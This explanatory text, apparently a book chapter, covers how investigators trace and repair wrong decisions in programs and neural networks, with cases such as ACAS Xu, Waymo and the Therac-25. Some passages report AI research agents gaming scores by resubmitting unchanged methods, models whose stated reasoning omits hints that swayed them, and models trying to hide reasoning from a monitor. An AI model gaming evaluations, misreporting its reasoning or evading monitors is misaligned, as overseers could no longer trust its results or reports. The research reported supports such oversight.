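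To find out how a model treats similar cases, an investigator has to change the input and run the model again. Exact replay makes the results much easier to interpret. If the same input always gives the same output, and the output changes when the investigator moves the intruder by ten feet, the move must have caused the change.

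## Finding the cause of a wrong decision

After a replay reproduces a wrong decision, investigators still have to find its cause. In a hand-written program, they can usually trace it to a faulty line of code or a faulty requirement. A neural network can make a mistake even when no line of its code is faulty, and the methods for investigating it give less certain answers.

### Debugging a written program

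The program in the earlier example should withhold instructions to climb or descend if the aircraft is descending and is either below 900 feet or has an invalid height reading. Suppose it gave no such instruction when an intruder was nearby, even though the aircraft was climbing, and replaying the sensor messages reproduces the error.

A real log might hold thousands of messages, most of them irrelevant to the failure. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) describes delta debugging, which removes the irrelevant ones automatically. It splits the messages in half and tests each half. If one half still causes the failure, it discards the other. If neither does, it splits the messages into smaller pieces, then tests each piece alone and all the messages except that piece. It stops when removing any one of the remaining messages makes the failure disappear.

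Suppose the log has eight messages. At the start, an intruder is close and the aircraft is descending through 2,000 feet with a valid height reading. Message 3 reports that the reading has become invalid, and message 6 reports that the aircraft has begun to climb. The table shows the tests that matter.

| Messages kept | Wrongly silent? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, or 5–8 | No | Cut into four pairs |
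| Any single pair | No | Remove one pair at a time |
| 3–8 | Yes | Discard 1 and 2 |
| 3–6 | Yes | Discard 7 and 8 |
| 3, 5 and 6 | Yes | Discard 4 |
| 3 and 6 | Yes | Discard 5 |
| 3 alone, or 6 alone | No | Stop |

The failure therefore occurs only with both an invalid reading and a climb. Cleve and Zeller used the same method on a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when someone printed it. After 57 tests, they had reduced the page from 896 lines to one.

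The method can be slow, because n elements can require up to n² + 3n tests, or about a million for 1,000 messages. The result is not always the smallest possible, since removing two elements at once might still leave the failure in place. The test must also distinguish the original failure from correct behaviour that looks the same. If a shortened log no longer contains the intruder, the program should be silent, but a test that checks only for silence would count that as the same fault.

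The programmer can now look for the fault in the code:

```
1  low = (height < 900);
2  descending = (vertical_speed < 0);
3  volume = night ? 60 : 80;
4  inhibit = (descending && low) || invalid;
5  if (threat && !inhibit) announce(instruction, volume);
```

Line 5 made no announcement because line 4 had set "inhibit" to true, using the results of lines 1 and 2. Line 3 only sets the loudness, so the programmer can ignore it. The lines that could have affected the value of "inhibit" form a program slice. A static slice includes every line that could affect the value in any run, while a dynamic slice includes only lines executed in the failing run. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) illustrates this with a function that halves even numbers and triples odd ones before adding 1. The static slice contains both calculations, but for an input of 3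 the dynamic slice leaves out the halving.

Another approach, statistical debugging, runs the program on many inputs and looks for lines that run mostly when it fails. If F is the share of failing runs that execute a line and P the share of passing runs that do, one common score is

F / (F + P)

Statistical fault localization scores how suspicious each line of a program is by dividing the share of failing tests that run it by the sum of that share and the share of passing tests that run it. *Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (Soremekun, Kirschner and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to a function that should return the middle of three numbers but returns 1 for 2, 1 and 3. The faulty line runs in the only failing test and in one of the five passing tests, so it scores 1/(1 + 0.2) = 0.83. A line that runs in every test scores 0.5.

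One study compared slicing with statistical debugging on 457 bugs in C programs. When a program had a single fault, a programmer following the slice would read 21 per cent of the code on average before reaching the fault, against 26 per cent with the best statistical formula. Checking the five most suspicious lines first and then switching to the slice reduced this to 15 per cent. These percentages correspond to only 30 to 51 lines, so they may not carry over to very large programs. Statistical debugging did better than slicing when a program had several faults.

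If an older version handled the same input correctly, the programmer can also search the program's history for the change that caused the error. Git, a program for storing versions of code, automates this with a command called bisect. It picks a version halfway between a good one and a bad one, the programmer or a script tests it, and the result rules out half of the remaining versions. With 675 versions left, about ten more tests are enough. If the programmer has to skip versions that don't run, the search may end with several versions that could have introduced the error.

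Bisecting is less helpful when the version that introduced the fault contains many changes. Cleve and Zeller investigated a fault in the debugger GDB that appeared after an update changed 178,000 lines. They split the update into 8,721 smaller changes and used delta debugging to find the one that caused the failure. This took 470 tests, or 97 when they grouped the changes by function.

The fault in the five-line program is in line 4, where the brackets are in the wrong place, so any invalid reading sets "inhibit" to true, even in a climb. To confirm this, the programmer moves the brackets and reruns both the two-message input and the full log. Cleve and Zeller argue that only such an experiment can prove a cause, because analysing the code can at most rule causes out. But the experiment doesn't prove the repair is right. Deleting "|| invalid" would also end the silence, but the program would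 then issue instructions in descents where it should withhold them.

### Faults in the program that trains a network

A neural network also depends on the written program that trains it. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) discusses a question from a developer who could not find out why a classifier performed badly. The program used a loss function meant for yes-or-no questions, but the classifier had to choose between several categories. Such a program can finish without an error message and still produce a poor network.

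Several tools try to find such faults by monitoring training or checking the program against a list of rules. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested four of them on 22 faulty programs. In 13 of these, software had deliberately injected the fault. The other nine were the only ones an earlier study could reliably reproduce from a collection of 58 faults reported by developers.

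Recall is the share of the real faults that a tool found, and precision is the share of its reports that were right. In one program with five known faults, the tool DeepFD reported two faults, one of them correctly, so its recall was 0.2 and its precision 0.5. None of the tested tools had an average recall above 0.31 or an average precision above 0.23.

These scores are partly too harsh, because a badly trained network can often be repaired in more than one way. The team changed the settings one at a time, retrained each version ten times, and looked for combinations that worked at least as well as the known repair. They found dozens for some programs. When they counted these as correct too, DeepFD's recall rose to 0.61 and its precision to 0.41. However, they compared each answer with the repair it most resembled, so a tool also had more chances of being right by luck.

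In another respect the scores are generous, because before scoring the researchers removed misleading advice that a developer would have had to deal with. For 20 of the 22 programs, for example, the tool UMLAUT recommended adding a standard final step called softmax, which most of those networks already had.

In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) gave the same programs to the language model GPT-4. It found every injected fault. Its recall was 0.84 overall and 0.62 on the real faults alone, or 0.91 and 0.79 with the alternative repairs. But it suggested six or seven causes per program, and even with the alternative repairs its precision was only 0.46. Its answers also varied between runs, despite using the setting meant to minimise randomness. The real faults came from public websites, so GPT-4 may have seen some of the solutions during training.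 GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

Tools that learn to recognise faults from past training runs can also fail on programs they have not seen. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, collected 5,542 runs of 38 programs with injected faults and trained a simple classifier to tell four types of fault apart. It scored 0.469 when the test included other runs of programs it had already seen, but 0.279 on new programs, where guessing would score 0.25. In a related test with six types of fault, Jahan shuffled the fault labels within each program, which broke the link between each run and its fault. The score fell only from 0.47 to 0.41, so the classifier had mostly learned which faults were common in which program.

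Failures in which the loss exploded were much easier to recognise in new programs. This happened in 219 runs, nearly always during the first pass through the data. Given one of these runs and a stable one, a classifier using measurements from that pass could identify the exploding run about 98 per cent of the time. *Deep4ge* (2026) provides a larger collection of 14,227 runs, but its faults were also injected.

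Morovati and colleagues extended the search to the data and to the computer that runs the deployed network. On 100 faulty scripts, their tool identified 84 per cent of the data problems and every case in which training and deployment used mismatched software libraries.

All these tools diagnose a network that performs badly overall. They are much less useful when a network works well on nearly every input but fails on one. Morovati and colleagues note that a single wrong classification doesn't necessarily mean the system has a fault.

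### When no line is wrong

Suppose an ACAS Xu network gives a turn where the table gives "clear of conflict", even though the training program and the code that runs the network are correct. A programmer can slice backwards from the score for a strong right turn, but the slice contains 13,101 of the network's 13,305 weights and biases, all except the 204 that feed directly into the other four scores. Bisecting old versions can show which retraining introduced the mistake, but retraining usually changes every weight, so the programmer has no short list of changes to read.

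Investigators can instead look for the training examples that led to the output, the values inside the network that produced it, or a change to the input that would have prevented it.

### Tracing an output to training examples

The direct way to find out whether a training example caused a mistake is to retrain the network without it. The large ACAS Xu network took four days to train, so checking 100 examples one after another would take more than a year. Retraining also introduces the random variation described earlier.

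Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, published in 2017. For a network trained on n examples, removing example z changes the loss on a test case t by roughly

(1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how much the loss on z would change if that weight rose slightly. ∇L(t) is the same for the test case t. H describes how the gradients change as the weights move. A negative result means that removing the example z would reduce the error.

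For example, suppose a model has only one weight and always outputs the average of its 100 training values, which is 3. One of those values is 13, and the right answer in the test case is 2. If the loss is half the squared error, the test loss is 0.5, the gradients are 3 − 2 = 1 for the test case and 3 − 13 = −10 for the training value 13, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 13 will change the test loss by 1 × (−10)/100 = −0.1. The real change is −0.096, because the average falls to about 2.90 and the loss to about 0.404.

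The estimate is less reliable for larger models. The formula assumes that training has reached a point where small changes no longer help, but training of deep networks often stops earlier. In one of Koh and Liang's tests on a small image network, predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86, but later researchers found much weaker agreement in deeper networks. H would also have 177 million entries for just one small ACAS Xu network, so researchers have to approximate it for large models.

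In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues applied a successor of this method to a language model with 8 billion weights, to find the training passages from which it had learned particular facts. To check a passage's influence, they trained the model on it for one more step and measured how much more likely the fact became. The passages their method found had more influence than those an ordinary text search found, but the text search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. An investigator who finds a training document containing a model's wrong answer therefore can't assume that the document caused it.

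Even a correct estimate of each training example's influence may not help much. If a network withholds an instruction at 910 feet, thousands of examples may each have moved its threshold by a fraction of a foot, and removing any one of them would not change the decision.

### Changing the values inside the network

An investigator can also pause the network halfway and change a value. The faulty two-node network described earlier should return its input unchanged, but it returns 6 for an input of 5. Its first hidden node holds 6 and its second holds 0. If the investigator sets the first node to 5, the output becomes 5. The share of the error that a change removes is

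(wrong output − new output) / (wrong output − right output)

which is (6 − 5)/(6 − 5) = 1, so the first node accounts for the whole error. In a larger network, the investigator usually takes the replacement value from a run on a similar input that the network handled correctly. This method is called activation patching.

In large language models, a single node usually takes part in many unrelated calculations, so its value is hard to interpret. In circuit tracing, researchers train a second, more readable model to imitate the original model's inner layers. The second model has many more units, called features, and only a few are active at once, so researchers can often tell what each one responds to. They then draw a graph of which features affect which others, and test the graph by changing the corresponding values in the original model.

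In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied this method to the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then used that to reach Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it used the intermediate step.

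"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. The graphs describe a more readable model that imitates the original imperfectly, and the part it misses may contain the cause of the mistake. Interventions can also mislead. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate, so a part that mattered can look unimportant. Replacing a value can also put the network into a state that no real input would produce.

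### Changing the input

A counterfactual input is a changed version of the original that gives a different output. The investigator usually wants the smallest such change, which means finding the input x′ that minimises

distance(x, x′), provided that the output for x′ is the desired one

For a small network, a verifier can sometimes prove that no input change below a certain size would alter the output. Katz and colleagues did this for three inputs to an ACAS Xu network.

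A counterfactual, a change to the input that would have changed the decision, is easy to understand and can be found without access to the weights, but one decision can have many. Suppose the program withholds an instruction when an aircraft is descending through 890 feet. It would have issued one at 900 feet, or if the aircraft had been climbing. Which change is smaller depends on how many feet of altitude are treated as equivalent to one foot per second of vertical speed. With camera images, the smallest change is often a faint pattern of noise that no person would notice. This shows that the network is fragile, but not which part of the scene it relied on.

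A more informative change is to keep removing parts of the input as long as the model's prediction stays the same. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) does this with delta debugging. If a network still reports a runway sign when only grass is left in the image, it was relying on the grass.

### Explanations that don't report the cause

Some methods produce an explanation without testing it by an intervention. A saliency map, for example, colours the pixels of an image by how strongly they supposedly affected the output. If a network classifies a photograph as a stop sign and the map highlights the sign, that is not enough to conclude that the network recognised the sign.

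Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. A map that explains the network's decision should then change completely. Some methods passed, including the plain gradient, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed. These maps mostly traced the edges in the image, so they would have outlined the sign whatever the network had learned.

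Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning includes what changed the answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Both models are now old, so current ones may have different rates.

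Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch in arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one.

Written reasoning may be more reliable when a model can't solve a problem without it. In 2025 Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models tasks hard enough to require written steps, and found that the models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read those steps. Models can easily use a hint without writing anything down, so tests that rely on hints may make stated reasoning look less reliable than it would be on harder problems. An investigator should still treat stated reasoning as a possible explanation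 and test it by changing the input.

### Should high-stakes decisions use only models that people can read?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued against explaining networks after the fact in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, can be fitted to data, as a network is, but people can follow how it reaches each decision.

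Her main argument is that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to the model. If it matched the model in every case, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, an investigator may not know whether the case at hand is in the other 10 per cent.

She also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicted an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check these rules and notice a wrong age or number of offences. COMPAS can use more than 100 facts and its formula is secret, so a typing error could go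 unnoticed. The comparison shows only that COMPAS's secrecy and complexity added little accuracy, not that the three rules are fair or accurate enough for a court.

The usual reply is that readable rules work when the inputs are already meaningful quantities, such as age, but not when they are raw pixels or sound. Strong evidence supports this. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs had five guesses at what each photograph showed. The winning neural network missed the right answer for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, and the best rival, which relied on features designed by people, missed it for 26.2 per cent. Networks have improved greatly since then, and no readable list of rules about pixels has come close to their accuracy.

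Rudin proposes building networks that are interpretable by design. In 2019, she and her colleagues built one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples, so it can show, for instance, which training image a wing resembles. Its accuracy on 200 species was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks. But the network learns what counts as similar, and Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in 2021 that it could match parts that look nothing alike to a person, and that compressing an image could change the matches. The network does base its decisions on these comparisons, but they don't always mean what a viewer would assume.

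Rudin's argument is convincing for ACAS Xu. The inputs are seven meaningful quantities, and an exact table exists, computed from known costs and probabilities. A network saves memory, but the exact diagrams save about as much when there is only one intruder. An investigator couldn't read the diagrams either, because they are far too large, but could use those costs and probabilities to make sense of an advisory.

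No such table exists for a camera that has to find a runway, so developers will probably need a network. They can still limit its role. For example, the network could output only the runway's position, and a written rule could determine whether the aircraft should continue its approach. If the system logs that position, an investigator can tell whether the network misplaced the runway or the rule gave the wrong result for a correct position.

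## Repairing a fault without creating others

Once investigators have found the cause of a wrong decision, engineers have to fix it without causing new errors. In a hand-written program, they can usually change a few lines and work out which behaviour those lines affect. Retraining a neural network can change its output for any input, so engineers have to check for new errors across all kinds of input.

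### Patching a written program

The programmer repairs the five-line program from the last section by moving the brackets in line 4:

`inhibit = descending && (low || invalid);`

The programmer then works out what else the change could affect, which engineers call impact analysis. Slicing also works forwards, from a change to the code it can affect. Line 5 uses "inhibit", so the change can affect whether the program announces an instruction, but not the volume, which doesn't depend on "inhibit". The links between code and requirements show which tests concern line 4.

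Finally, the programmer runs the regression suite, the tests that the program should still pass after every change. It now includes a test for this fault, with an invalid reading in a climb. The older tests guard against a bad repair. For example, deleting "|| invalid" would make the new test pass, but one of the four coverage tests described earlier would fail.

A small change to a hand-written program can also affect distant parts of it. The changed task may share memory with another, or the patch may slow one task down and expose a race condition. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues found that at least 15 to 24 per cent of sampled repairs to large operating systems were incorrect and had affected users.

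Repairing a table computed by a written procedure can have even wider effects. If an engineer overwrites one advisory in an ACAS Xu table, the output changes only for that grid point, although the values stored for earlier states will still be based on the old advisory. But if the engineer increases the penalty for an alert and recomputes the tables, dynamic programming propagates the change back through earlier states, and any entry may change. A computer can at least compare the old and new tables and list every advisory that differs.

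### Why retraining can change anything

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google summed up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). A learned model mixes its inputs, so a change in one input can alter the weights that training gives to all the others. Changing the training settings or the choice of examples can do the same.

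The faulty two-node network described earlier, whose first hidden node has a weight of 1.5 and a bias of −1.5, correctly returns 3 for an input of 3 but returns 6 for an input of 5. If a training program uses only the input 5, it can correct the error by lowering the bias to −2.5, but the network then returns 2 instead of 3 for an input of 3. Training on both inputs could produce the correct weight of 1 and bias of 0. Developers therefore keep the old examples when they retrain, but they can't include every input that a camera might produce.

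Average accuracy can hide new faults in a retrained network. Suppose developers test the old and new versions on the same 10,000 cases, and accuracy rises from 95 to 96 per cent. The new version gets 100 more cases right overall, but it could still fail on some that the old version handled correctly.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 |

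The update repaired 300 cases and broke 200, so the new version is more accurate overall. It is still more dangerous than the old one if the repaired cases were false alarms and the new errors are missed runways.

Researchers call the 200 broken cases negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures them as a share of all cases, which gives 2 per cent here. Other researchers divide by the 9,500 cases that the old version got right, which gives 2.1 per cent. The two rates differ much more when the old version was often wrong. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) instead measures negative flips as a share of the new version's errors, which gives 200 out of 400, or 50 per cent.

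### How often updates break things

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The old versions solved between 43 and 125 of 164 programming tasks, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of the tasks that their predecessors had solved. Each update therefore broke at least 8 per cent of the working answers, even though the new versions were 4 to 20 percentage points more accurate on average across all the types of task.

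*MUSCLE* (2024) reports that updates with small gains in accuracy tend to cause more negative flips, where a right answer becomes wrong. In one multiple-choice test, moving a system from the language model Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised its score from 72.74 to 72.91 per cent, but 10.27 per cent of the answers went from right to wrong. About as many must have gone from wrong to right, because the score barely changed.

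An update can also leave an answer correct but make it fragile, so that a slight change in the input now makes it wrong. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) counts these cases separately, because an ordinary accuracy test doesn't detect them.

Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model partly to imitate the old one, a technique called distillation. *MUSCLE* does this with a small add-on to the new model. In the Llama test, the add-on cut negative flips to 6.10 per cent and raised accuracy to 79.53 per cent. For an update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, however, negative flips rose from 3.09 to 3.33 per cent. Imitation can also preserve the old model's mistakes, so developers have to choose where to apply it.

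*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that retraining on the old and new data together still produced many negative flips, cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. It proposes moving each weight only part of the way from its old value to its retrained one, which reduces negative flips but gives up some of the change made by retraining.

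Operators can also keep the old model running and send it the requests on which the new one seems most likely to fail. Sheng and Lu sent 10 per cent of requests to the old model. In the best case they highlight, this caught 29.4 per cent of the negative flips (requests the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong) and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In others, it introduced about as many errors as it corrected. They also chose the warning signs of likely failure after seeing the results, so an operator would have to test those signs on new data.

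### Retraining to remove a particular fault

Large language models have faults that developers can describe and measure but can't trace to a line of code, such as agreeing with a user's false belief or obeying instructions hidden in a document. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, used AI agents to search for training methods to reduce ten such faults. Each agent spent up to 48 hours proposing a method, training a small language model for about 30 minutes, checking the scores and trying again.

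The score for each safety test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. If the original model scored 60 per cent and the retrained one 80, the share would be (80 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. This mean is zero if any test shows no improvement.

For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In separate week-long runs, the agents reduced all ten faults simultaneously in models with 32 and 72 billion weights. The agents' methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, as the agents could. When the agents optimised for only one test, the gains didn't generalise. A developer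 who retrains a model until it passes the test that exposed a fault may therefore have improved little beyond the model's result on that test.

Chen and colleagues checked for side effects with tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the retrained model's score lay entirely below the interval for the original's. This limit is loose, because on a test of 1,000 questions where the original got 80 per cent right, a drop of up to about five points could pass. The check also compares averages, so a model could pass it while getting many questions wrong that the original got right.

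Luck can also inflate the results, because the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault and kept the best. Some agents exploited this by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. This was one of the main kinds of cheating the researchers found. They excluded the runs that involved cheating, which made up 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 runs.

### Editing the weights directly

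Engineers can also calculate a change to a few weights instead of retraining the model. The best-known method, ROME, comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) by Meng, Bau and colleagues. It treats one layer of a language model as a memory that links a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, to facts about it. It then changes that layer's weights to link the subject to a different fact.

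Suppose a node computes 1 × a + 2 × b, and an engineer wants it to return 3 instead of 1 when a = 1 and b = 0. The smallest change raises the first weight from 1 to 3. The result is still 2 when a = 0 and b = 1, but it rises from 3 to 5 when both are 1. The edit guarantees the new value for one input to the layer, but it also changes the result for every other input that overlaps with it. ROME uses statistics about common inputs to limit this side effect. A later method, *AlphaEdit* (2025) by Fang, Jiang and colleagues, selects changes that have almost no effect on the layer's output for a large sample of other facts.

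Model edits often fail to make even the intended change in realistic use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that edits succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time, against 96.8 per cent in earlier reports, mainly because earlier tests had given the model the correct preceding words at each step of the answer and checked only whether it predicted the next one. When the researchers made many edits in succession, the methods failed drastically by the thousandth. An engineer who edits a model therefore needs to test it as thoroughly as after retraining, however few weights have changed.

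### Repairs that come with a proof

*Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (Cohen and Strichman, 2022) uses a solver to search for new weights with which no input in a stated range violates a given property. This is harder than verifying an existing network, but if the solver succeeds, the repaired network comes with a proof that the property holds throughout that range.

The proof covers only that property. Suppose the two-node network must never return more than its input for inputs from 0 to 10. The faulty version violates this for inputs above 3. Lowering the first node's bias to −5 satisfies the property, but the network then returns 0 for 3, a new error. Cohen and Stricman therefore also have the solver keep the network's decisions as close as possible to the original ones, and they report only a mild loss of accuracy. But their method works only on networks with up to a few hundred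 weights and biases, far fewer than an ACAS Xu network has.

Developers can repair larger networks if they need a guarantee only for a list of inputs. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) use the original network to determine which ReLU nodes are on for each input, and a copy to calculate the output. They edit one layer of the copy. Because this edit can't turn any nodes on or off, the output changes in proportion to the change in the weights, and a standard solver can find the smallest edit that corrects the whole list. They still had to test how much the edit worsened results on other inputs.

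### Putting a written rule around the model

A written rule can correct a network's output without changing its weights. For example, engineers could add a rule that replaces "clear of conflict" with a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead and closer than 2,000 feet. The network's advisories stay the same in all other encounters, and testers can check the rule like any other code. But the rule works only if the system recognises the situation. A rule about school buses won't be applied if the detection network misses the bus.

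A rule added to correct a network's output may stop working when developers next retrain the network. Suppose a network estimates height from a camera image and reads 20 feet too low, so engineers add a line of code that raises every estimate by 20 feet. If retraining later removes the error, the combined system will read 20 feet too high. Sculley and colleagues warn that if engineers stack such corrections, improving any one part can eventually make the whole system worse.

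### Waymo and the school buses

In 2025 an update to Waymo's driverless taxis caused an older feature to misbehave. The cars have to stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. The older feature makes them move if they are blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. When a car was waiting for a stopped school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus, and the car drove past. A test of the older feature with the old predictions would not have revealed the fault.

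The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September and links 12 traffic citations to the fault. It installed a repair on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles but involved no further update, because they already had the repair.

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more illegal passes by Waymo cars after the company told it on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have received the repair. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists later violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which that delay can't explain. The district had counted 19 violations by late November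 and 24 by mid-January. The rate may have fallen, but the second period was short and included school holidays.

A violation after the repair doesn't necessarily have the same cause as the earlier ones. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The November repair could have worked as intended without preventing this violation.

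In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the repair. This doesn't prove that the repair failed, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year had passed since the repair. To compare the two periods, investigators would need to know how often the cars met stopped school buses in each, and which incidents had the same cause as the original ones. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, but that period includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

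### Approving changes in advance

Waymo installed its repair without waiting for the regulator's approval. A week after Waymo had finished, an NHTSA official was still asking whether a fix existed, as an e-mail in Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) shows. Makers of medical devices in the United States, by contrast, generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If they had to submit a new application every time they retrained a model, improvements would reach patients slowly.

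Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

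Suppose a network detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining with images from new types of scanner. The manufacturer would have to test each new version on X-rays kept out of training. The plan might require the new version to detect at least 95 per cent of the collapsed lungs, with the detection rate falling by no more than one percentage point on any scanner already in use. The manufacturer could release only versions that passed. Adding pneumonia detection would require a new application, because the plan covers only the device's original purpose.

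A plan could also limit negative flips. The update in the 10,000-case example would satisfy a rule that accuracy must not fall, but a limit of 100 negative flips would block it. The manufacturer would also need fresh test images from time to time, because if it retrained the network 20 times and tested every version on the same images, one version might pass by luck.

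## What investigators could reconstruct after real accidents

Investigators have to establish what happened before engineers can repair a fault, but the evidence may be incomplete or held by the company under suspicion. In two of the five cases below, the Therac-25 radiation overdoses and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, people wrote the logic by hand. In two more, an Uber test car and a Tesla on Autopilot relied partly on learned models to recognise what was ahead. In the fifth, AI agents broke into another company's systems. Nobody died in that case, and it left an unusually large record.

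### The Therac-25: readable code and almost no record

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how a computer-controlled radiation machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The machine, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. Producing X-rays takes about 100 times as much beam current as electron treatment, so a turntable first has to move a target and a filter into the beam's path. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware that blocked the beam if something was wrong. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection.

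The first three overdoses left investigators very little evidence. In Marietta, Georgia, the Therac-25's printout feature was off, so the treatment left no paper record. The hospital's physicist later estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a typical dose is about 200. In Hamilton, Ontario, the screen showed "no dose" after each of five attempts. AECL couldn't reproduce the failure, so it guessed that a switch on the turntable was to blame. It improved the switch system and announced that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, but admitted that it could not be sure of the cause.

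When a patient at the next hospital, in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn, the staff did not believe the machine could have malfunctioned because of the announced improvement. They had already thrown away the slotted trays that might have explained the stripes. They X-rayed the patient's heating pad to compare its wires with the burn, and finally recorded the cause as unknown.

Investigators made progress only after two patients in Tyler, Texas, received fatal overdoses. In March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons, and started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain, and showed that it had delivered only 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She resumed treatment, as operators routinely did. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads. Two AECL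 engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the message, and the hospital put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction while treating the second patient, and the message appeared again.

This time the operator remembered exactly what she had done. She and Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, repeated the entry until they could produce the error message at will, and found that it appeared only when they made the correction quickly. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him that the correction had to be fast.

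The program took about eight seconds to set the magnets that bend the beam. It should have checked for operator corrections throughout, but after the first short delay it cleared the flag that triggered the check. A correction during the remaining seconds changed the display and the turntable but left the beam at its X-ray settings. The fault was a race condition, so a tester who typed slowly would never have seen it.

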